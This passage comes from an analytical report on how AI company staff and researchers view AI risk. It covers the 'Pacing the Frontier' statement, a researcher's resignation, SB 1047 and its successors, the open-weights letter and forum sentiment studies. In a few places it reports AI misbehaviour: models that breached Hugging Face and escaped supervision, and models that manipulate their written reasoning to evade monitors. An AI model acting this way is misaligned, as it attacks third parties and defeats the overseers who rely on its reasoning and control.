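| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Even if all 1,400 people who had signed by September worked for these three companies, they would make up 5.3% of the companies' combined staff. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because the signatories from Google included people in other parts of the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. Meta had 62 signatories on the first day, but Trask gives no headcount for it.

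These are also shares of all employees, including recruiters and salespeople, some of whom signed. If half of Anthropic's staff were technical and all its signatories came from that half, about 20% of its technical staff would have signed. Readers cannot tell from the list how many signatories built models, because Anthropic and OpenAI give the title "Member of Technical Staff" to both safety researchers and model builders, and many signatories gave no title.

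Staff who had not signed were not necessarily opposed, especially since Trask counted on the first day. Signing was unusually easy for people at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies endorsed the statement, so employees could sign without defying their employer. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. At Anthropic, employees who signed were also publicly agreeing with their chief executive. The high share there may partly reflect this approval, though Anthropic may also employ more people who worry about AI, or the organisers may have known more of its staff.

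Even with approval, employees of both companies were among the 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, who signed anonymously on the first day. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. On the day its chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web.

In May 2026, an outsider had proposed a much more demanding commitment in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* Employees would promise to stop advancing AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier company promised the same, and their names would stay secret until enough people had joined. The proposal lists reasons why even worried employees might refuse. They could lose their income or their job, and some foreign workers would then have 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor their visa. Others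 might doubt that a walkout would achieve anything. *Pacing the Frontier* required no such sacrifice, so it shows that many employees wanted the option of slowing down, but not how much they would give up for it.

### Why the statement came in July 2026

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited it as a clear warning in his comment on the statement. But the breach cannot fully explain the statement, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, on 4 June. The breach probably persuaded more people to support an idea that was already circulating.

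The signatories gave the automation of AI research as their main reason, and many had seen it happen in their own jobs. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Alex Cloud, who works there, said that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for additions, but now he gave instructions and Claude ran the experiments. Joseph said that models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasted this speed with the slowness of political institutions.

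OpenAI published its own figures in September, after the statement. According to Fortune (2026), its researchers had each run more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours because agents now solved most of the problems colleagues used to bring. But people still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

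Some AI company staff described changing their minds. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder to find. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had been surprised every few months by how fast AI advanced, even though she kept revising her predictions.

Others had worried for years before they said so in public. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. They stayed at the office, trying to take this in and wondering how to alert people. Public statements alone would date his concern to 2026. Opinion inside the companies therefore changed more gradually than the sudden appearance of so many signatures suggests.

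### Could one company slow down alone?

The signatories' claim that no company can slow down alone drew immediate objections. The Next Web quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies held back.

People often describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Suppose that a company gains *g* by continuing, that stopping would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by *d*, and that the catastrophe would cost the company and its people *L*. It should stop alone if

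*dL* > *g*.

In a prisoner's dilemma *g* is always the larger, so nobody stops first.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the situation has become so dangerous that nobody at a frontier company should be working to make AI more capable. He adds that if one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to do the same. Irving would prefer an industry agreement, and laws or treaties even more, but fears that these could take years. He also concedes that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is.

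The disagreement is mostly about *d*. If competitors would take the place of a company that stopped, *d* would be close to zero. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may even think *d* is negative, meaning that stopping would make the world less safe. This belief is convenient for the company, but it could still be true.

OpenAI's conduct gives Irving some support. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, so a leading company could stop some of its work without waiting for an agreement. But the race continued, and OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving that companies should stop alone, though he was less sure than two weeks earlier. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had raised a similar doubt in April in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), where she asked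 what exactly made it so hard for the people involved to agree not to build more dangerous AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September, two model builders went further than *Pacing the Frontier*. On the 6th, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had relied on reading its models' written reasoning to detect bad intentions, but this was becoming less dependable because models had become better at manipulating their reasoning and could do more without writing it out. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had agreed on safety standards.

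Although he was asking for a slower race, he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. The best argument he knew for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence against other AI.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, the last four months at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He called Anthropic irresponsible within six weeks of signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the company endorsed.

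He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that things were speeding up and "not under control". No single breakthrough made him leave. He did not call the companies' safety work fake, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he expected the pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners, and thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

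Coxon also said that, in his experience, many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. According to TechSpot, he also said that senior employees were more worried than their colleagues. This fits the signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, who included a much larger share of the most prominent people than of staff in general. But the organisers may have approached prominent people first, and Coxon's impression of two companies is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

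Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance at more than 10% that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, a safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI and was joining the board of its foundation, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

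All four worked on safety. Their support makes Coxon's description of Anthropic more credible, but it adds little evidence that other pretraining researchers shared his view. Hubinger's estimate is also personal and far from typical of the field, where ESPAI's 2023 median was 5% for the next hundred years.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what people were supposed to do. The Washington Times (2026) reported a partial answer from Coxon, who thought that the Hugging Face breach had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable but did not believe that the United States was on track to prevent a global race.

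### How many people saw the warnings

Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier ones that made much the same point:

| Author and date | Work | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Safety | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Safety | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining | Over 150 million in about two days |

View counts measure public attention to a post, not whether the author's colleagues agree with it. They fell by more than 80% between Leike's post and Sharma's, then rose 150-fold in seven months, and opinion inside the companies is unlikely to have changed that much. Some of the people who saw Coxon's post must have thought it absurd.

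Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many Americans were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. He also points to the "availability cascade", a term used by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim, whether true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Coxon's job may have helped too, since someone who had trained the models was harder to dismiss as a person whose job is to worry about AI, but three posts cannot show how much it mattered.

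### Are the warnings marketing?

Coxon wrote in the post that "this is not a marketing stunt", but Hubinger's reply also raised suspicions of marketing. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that some people considered the reply a blunder, while others saw a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport treated the reply as something worse than advertising.

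Coxon's best answer was that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because employees receive their first shares after six months and he left after four. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares could have given him a motive, but publicly accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise their price.

Staff who stayed at AI companies could still have had commercial motives for their statements. Hubinger's statement could have helped Anthropic by convincing investors that its technology was powerful, but he also told them that the company had no plan for controlling it, which a marketing department would probably have left out. The companies themselves are easier to suspect, because endorsing *Pacing the Frontier* gave them a reputation for responsibility without requiring them to slow down. Critics also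 suspected the largest companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out, a motive that could explain an executive's signature better than an engineer's.

Another defence is that staff know things the public does not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that companies work with new models weeks before releasing them and see early data from future models months ahead. This early access may explain why a warning seems exaggerated to someone who has used only the current chatbot. It cannot prove that the person giving the warning is sincere, because outsiders have no way to check.

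Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had just called for mandatory safety standards, which he said outside auditors could enforce. If Bores is right, the company was lobbying against a measure much like one Pachocki supported. That is a reason to distrust OpenAI's public position, but it also suggests that Pachocki was not simply repeating it.

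## Disputes over particular laws and open weights

Pew found in late 2024 that 56% of American AI experts worried there would be too little regulation. Around the same time, well-known practitioners disagreed over California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. Li and Ng both said they favoured some regulation of AI, so general support for regulation did not always translate into support for a particular bill.

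### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, by training it on additional data, took on the same duties if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. In mid-2024 an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the covered models as "not yet known to exist".

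The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer had to:

- secure the model, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training began
- test before release whether the model could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it
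- withhold the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

It also protected employees who reported dangers to the state. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30%. The attorney general could also seek damages.

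Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, amended it several times. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* summarises the largest set of changes. Calvin wrote it for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill.

| Provision | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
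| False statements about compliance | Perjury | Existing civil law on false documents |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning that creates new duties | No minimum cost | More than $10 million |
| Civil fines | No harm necessary | Only after harm or an imminent risk to public safety |

According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic had asked for the change to enforcement, and the attorney general could now sue only once harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text is less restrictive, because it limits only fines in this way and still lets the attorney general ask a court for an order to stop a violation. Fortune (2024) reported that, after the amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

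### Who supported it and who opposed it

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The bill required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them liable for a catastrophe they had taken reasonable care to prevent. Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction, and the four professors replied that companies who believed this should not mind being accountable for them. But such companies could still reasonably object, because tests, audits and lawyers cost money even if the catastrophe never happens.

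In September, employees of AI companies published their own statement supporting the bill, in which they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The bill's sponsors counted more than 120 current and former employees and over 70 academic researchers among its supporters, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*. Not all the signatories of the employees' statement were model builders. They included Hinton, the safety specialist Jan Leike and the head of legal at xAI, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). But those still at OpenAI supported specific duties that their employer was trying to defeat, which takes more conviction than signing a general warning.

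The opponents' *Open Letter* asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill and listed 228 signatures, though at least four people appear twice. The signatories included LeCun, the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, and Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI. Only about twenty gave a university affiliation, while roughly eighty were founders or chief executives. The list is therefore better evidence of opposition among startups than among academics, although the academics on it were prominent.

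Much of the disagreement was about what a government should regulate. Ng argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that regulating the technology instead of its applications was a basic mistake. He would have welcomed a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI-generated content, and more money for safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford likewise told the governor to "regulate use cases". Regulating uses works well when the user is a bank or a hospital that the state can inspect, but badly against someone secretly using a downloaded model to make a pathogen, which was the case that mattered to the bill's supporters. People who thought such misuse far-fetched had little reason to support regulating developers.

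### Liability for what other people do

Li (2024) objected in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng had made a similar complaint about an earlier draft. In a letter with Hugging Face and the open-source group EleutherAI, Mozilla (2024) pointed out that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

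The final text addressed the word-processor objection by excluding harm that the model had not caused or materially enabled, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But developers still had to consider what others might do with a model, including removing its safeguards. Someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning took on no duties, so the original developer remained responsible for dangers it should have foreseen. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury could reasonably find it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights under those conditions. Li was therefore right that the bill made developers answer for some misuse by others and that this would affect open models most, but wrong if she meant that developers would be liable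 however careful they had been.

Her best-known objection was that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would not build on a model that someone might delete. When she wrote this on 6 August, the draft could be read as covering copies that other people had downloaded, because it applied the shutdown duty to "a covered model" without qualification and mentioned the developer's control only for modified versions. The final text excluded those copies by requiring a shutdown only of models that the developer controlled.

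Other objections were wrong even about the drafts. Opponents at Caltech argued that nobody could guarantee a model's safety, but the standard they criticised explicitly "does not mean full certainty". Ng warned that developers might go to jail for perjury if they misjudged what a model could do. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have counted. The August amendments also removed the penalty.

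Ng's complaint that the bill was hard to follow was still partly justified after the amendments. Read literally, its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it seems to exclude the cheap modifications that worried people most. Lawyers could probably have worked out what the legislature meant, but a small developer might not want to pay them to do it.

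### Small companies and universities

The claim that SB 1047 placed duties on startups and academics was mistaken. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but argued that they might cross it if public investment grew. A university that had $100 million to train one model could presumably also afford to test it.

Mozilla feared that startups would soon reach the threshold as computing improved. The cost condition made this less likely. If training with 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a startup could do the same training for $50 million and the bill would not apply. The state could change the number of operations from 2027, but it could adjust the $100 million only for inflation.

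The better objection was that the bill would indirectly harm universities and small companies, which rarely train large models from scratch and depend on weights that large companies publish. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote in the *Open Letter* that the bill would make publishing these weights "far too risky". According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models, and that he had amended it in response to such concerns. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, said its concerns remained. The bill never took effect, so nobody can check Jain's prediction.

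### Was it regulatory capture?

Some of the veto letter's signatories called SB 1047 "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. The April 2024 article *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* argued that only big businesses could afford to make general-purpose tools if makers were liable for misuse. Ng expected companies to lobby the small board that would set standards.

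The companies' conduct doesn't fit the claim that they wanted the bill in order to keep competitors out of the market. OpenAI opposed it, and Fortune (2024) listed much of Big Tech among its critics. The bill's duties would have fallen on the largest developers, whereas a rule designed to protect them would burden everyone else. Anthropic did influence the text, but the change it obtained weakened enforcement for every covered company. That change is a reason to worry about corporate influence over safety laws, but it would not have kept a competitor out.

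Ng's concern about lobbying was more reasonable, and the final text only partly addressed it. The text barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, and it reserved one seat for the open-source community. But the board would still have approved the thresholds, so companies would have had a strong reason to lobby it. Opponents had financial interests too. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

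### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it set strict standards for even a large model's most basic functions.

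He was right that computing power is a crude measure of danger. But the threshold only determined which developers had to run tests, and whether they could then release a model depended on its risk. His argument also conflicts with Li's, because a law that covered small but dangerous models would impose duties on the small developers she wanted to protect.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked Li to help lead a group of experts who would propose new safeguards. Ng was less conciliatory, saying in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that some people had incentives to promote such laws through "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence.

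### Open source in the EU AI Act

Europe had been through a similar dispute in 2023. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly according to its use, the approach Ng later recommended to California. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models. GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other supporters of open source responded in July 2023 with a joint paper asking for lighter duties on open projects. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral.

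The compromise exempted open-source developers from some documentation duties, except for models that posed a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and sets no minimum cost. The joint paper had called for changes to the rules for open models and did not reject regulation as such, and Mozilla took the same position a year later.

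### Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act met less resistance

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, or prohibit the release of a dangerous model, so it leaves out most of what open-source developers had objected to in SB 1047.

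The successor to SB 1047 also asked for little that large companies had not already promised. California State Senator Wiener's office described the bill as turning their voluntary safety commitments into law. Li, the most prominent academic critic of SB 1047, had helped lead a group that had meanwhile published its report, and a California State Assembly committee added more of the report's recommendations to the new bill.

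The same committee recorded opposition to SB 53 from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups demanded amendments. The Chamber of Progress had also fought SB 1047. Researchers and open-source developers, however, did not campaign against SB 53 as they had against SB 1047.

Narrower duties explain this better than a change of opinion. Ng had called for more transparency about AI models immediately after the 2024 veto, and Li had offered to work with Wiener on a different law, so neither had to change their mind to accept a law based on disclosure. Practitioners who said nothing may also have been indifferent, since most engineers have no reason to read a law that affects a handful of companies.

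In September 2026, several legislators who had sponsored state AI safety laws went further and called on the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), including Wiener and two sponsors from Illinois, wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

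### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the dispute over open models became national. The Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American systems, and its developer published the weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter that followed to the resulting shock. Officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

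The launch version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August the total had passed 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which also lists Amazon and SpaceX. Every signatory is an organisation, so the letter shows what companies wanted but gives little evidence of how many of their engineers agreed.

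The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harm. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's output) as a legitimate technique.

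Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals or a foreign army. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

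Amodei rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes fix it the same day. Both sides could be right about different dangers, which is an argument for testing models for each danger separately.

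Both could also cite OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that month. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called it a live test of Amodei's argument that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable. But the models that escaped were OpenAI's, running under the company's supervision, so the breach supports Nvidia's reply that such risks are not unique to open systems. It shows how much damage a capable model can do, but not how much more damage would result from publishing the model's weights.

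Critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. The accusation continued into August, when Amodei wrote a long defence of the company's approach to regulation after the investor Gavin Baker made remarks on a podcast (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei's proposal would apply to Anthropic and exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. But a closed model might pass a test that an equally capable open model fails, because the closed model's developer can monitor users and block dangerous requests. Such a rule would favour Anthropic's business, but it would be justified if the difference in risk is real, which can't be determined from the company's motives.

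### Open weights and pacing

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared four days after the open-weights letter. It would be easy to assume that the two texts came from opposing camps, with builders of open models on one side and worried staff of closed laboratories on the other. The companies' positions were less tidy:

| Company | Open-weights letter | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Endorsed; 330 staff signed |
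| Google | Signed | 191 staff signed |
| Meta | Signed | 62 staff signed |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed; 533 staff signed |

On the saved first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*, 583 of the 1,134 signatories (51%) worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta. All three companies had supported open weights, so the same companies favored openness and employed people who wanted to be able to slow down. Those employees may have disagreed with their companies about open weights.

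OpenAI's choices fit the pattern of Altman's signatures in 2023. The company opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and fines, but two years later it backed two nonbinding letters. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios.

Someone could want frontier training to slow down and still want last year's models to be free for everyone. The two positions are harder to reconcile for frontier models. If a company published the weights of its strongest model, developers outside a pacing agreement could build on it without repeating the training that the agreement was meant to slow.

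## Discussion on Reddit, Hacker News and other forums

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, each on its own subject. Hacker News, run by the startup investor Y Combinator, is a list of links that programmers vote and comment on. Users of both sites comment without a pollster prompting them, and their comments are dated, so the archives might show how views changed from month to month. But unlike most people who sign open letters, most users are anonymous, and nobody knows how many of them build machine learning systems.

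### Reddit in the six months after ChatGPT

Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, searched Reddit for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "artificial intelligence" and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits. The comments date from the day of ChatGPT's release to 8 June 2023, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The data therefore have no baseline from before ChatGPT.

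The team used software to sort the comments into 232 topics. The most common was whether AI is conscious or intelligent (1,488 comments), and job automation came tenth (581). Neither extinction nor regulation was among the top ten, although "regulation" was a keyword for the topic about OpenAI and the AI industry. The top ten covered only 29% of the comments, so people may have discussed both subjects in the rest.

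Qi and colleagues compared technical and general forums using the ten subreddits with the most comments. They classified seven as technical based on their names and descriptions: r/singularity, r/technology, r/ArtificialInteligence (the forum's own spelling), r/artificial, r/aiwars, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT. The other three were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex.

Sorting subreddits into "technical" and "general" is a poor way to find practitioners, because "technical" here mostly means interested in AI. About 44% of the "technical" comments came from r/singularity, which is about the idea of runaway technological progress. r/aiwars, which also counted as technical, mostly hosts arguments about AI art. r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of Scott Alexander's former blog, many of whom are programmers, counted as general. r/MachineLearning, where researchers discuss papers,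 was not in the top ten.

The finding that technical forums were more polarised comes from LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, such as words that express anger or joy. Its scores are percentages of all the words in a comment, so the published differences convert as follows:

| Kind of word | Extra words per 10,000 in technical forums | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 17 | 5 to 30 |
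| Negative tone | −2 | −12 to 9 |
| Positive emotion | 6 | 0 to 11 |
| Negative emotion | 10 | 4 to 16 |

Qi and colleagues infer polarisation from the higher rates of both positive and negative emotional words on technical forums. But the differences are tiny, at about one extra negative word per thousand. Higher averages also don't show that people's opinions were further apart, because comments that each mixed enthusiasm with annoyance would produce the same result. Measuring polarisation would have required comparing the spread of opinions within each group.

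The team also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, label each comment as positive, neutral or negative. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones on r/technology, r/artificial and r/aiwars, but positive comments were more common on r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence. These technical forums differed partly because people who join a forum named after a product tend to like it.

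The University of Rochester's press release, *Who is more polarized about AI*, turned the comparison into one between the "tech community" and the general public. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed the stronger opinions to commenters' personal knowledge and cited Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman as examples of opposite views. His explanation may be right, but the study did not measure commenters' knowledge.

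Negative comments about AI also do not always express fear of it. One of the team's examples of negative sentiment came from a user who thought GPT-4 only tossed words around in an organised way, and called AI "just another marketing buzzword". Someone who thinks that is unlikely to worry about losing control of AI, yet GPT-3.5 gave the comment the same label it would give a warning of extinction. Its labels were also imprecise, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.7 out of 1 on 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand.

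Larger samples do not necessarily include more practitioners. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of trust on Reddit, used 109,448 posts from r/ChatGPT after cleaning, but only 895 from r/LanguageTechnology, a forum about natural language processing. r/ChatGPT opened the day after the chatbot's release, so it has no record of what its users thought before.

Changes in who posts can also look like changes in opinion. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found a rapid shift in the tone of tweets about AI, but traced it mainly to cryptocurrency. The most distinctive words in tweets about AI included "data" and "datascience" before ChatGPT, and "memecoins" and "binance" (a cryptocurrency exchange) afterwards. The tone of tweets on other subjects showed no abrupt change or significant long-term trend.

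### Jobs and other immediate worries

*AI as a threat?* (2025), a preprint, covers 72 Reddit forums for particular occupations, from actuaries to firefighters, between 2009 and 2024, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Many users worried that AI would take their jobs, but they also increasingly described using it at work. People in occupations that rely on mathematics and problem-solving worried less about being replaced.

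The study used the synthetic control method to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release. This method combines unaffected cases into an artificial comparison that tracks the affected case before an event, then uses any later gap between the two to estimate the event's effect. The results suggest that ChatGPT changed how people saw AI at work. The method gives stronger evidence of cause than comparing two dates, but cases that ChatGPT left unaffected are hard to find because people in almost every occupation heard about it.

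The result is only weak evidence that machine learning engineers worry little about their jobs, because it averages over many mathematical occupations and the data end in 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. It also doesn't cover views on catastrophic risk.

An informal analysis from early 2026 dealt with AI safety directly. Its author collected 7,178 Reddit posts from between 29 January and 1 March using 40 search terms, removed irrelevant forums and grouped the remaining 6,374 by similarity. This produced 23 recognisable clusters, on subjects from the EU AI Act to machine consciousness, and the largest held only about a tenth of the posts. The most negative clusters concerned immediate disruption:

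- the replacement of workers, including artists
- spam and other synthetic content
- broken trust in particular AI companies
- the misuse of AI in schools

Posts about regulation were close to neutral in tone. This fits the UCL survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry, but the method exaggerated the pattern. One search term was "AI replace jobs", which was bound to find people worried about their jobs. Someone describing their own redundancy will also probably sound angrier than someone summarising a law, even if the second person thinks AI could kill everyone.

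### AI stories on Hacker News

Hacker News is probably a better place to look for engineers than Reddit's large forums. Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at Fractal, analysed 24,910 stories that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) reports that 39 of them were about AI in the first quarter of 2019. The number rose from 89 in the last quarter of 2022 to 174 in the first quarter of 2023, as people began to discuss ChatGPT and then GPT-4.

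The reported figure for the third quarter of 2025, which was only half over, was 337. That seems too high, since the full data set contains about ten stories a day, and 337 would be roughly 70% of the stories from those six weeks. In the site's discussion of the analysis, preserved on frontpage, users who counted AI stories on the front page found between 6 and 13 out of about 30. If 337 was a projection for the whole quarter, the share would be about 36%, which fits their counts much better.

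Perkel also found that the share of AI stories with a negative tone rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest since ChatGPT's release. FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* adds that the model GPT-5-mini classified the stories and that 52% of all AI discussion was positive.

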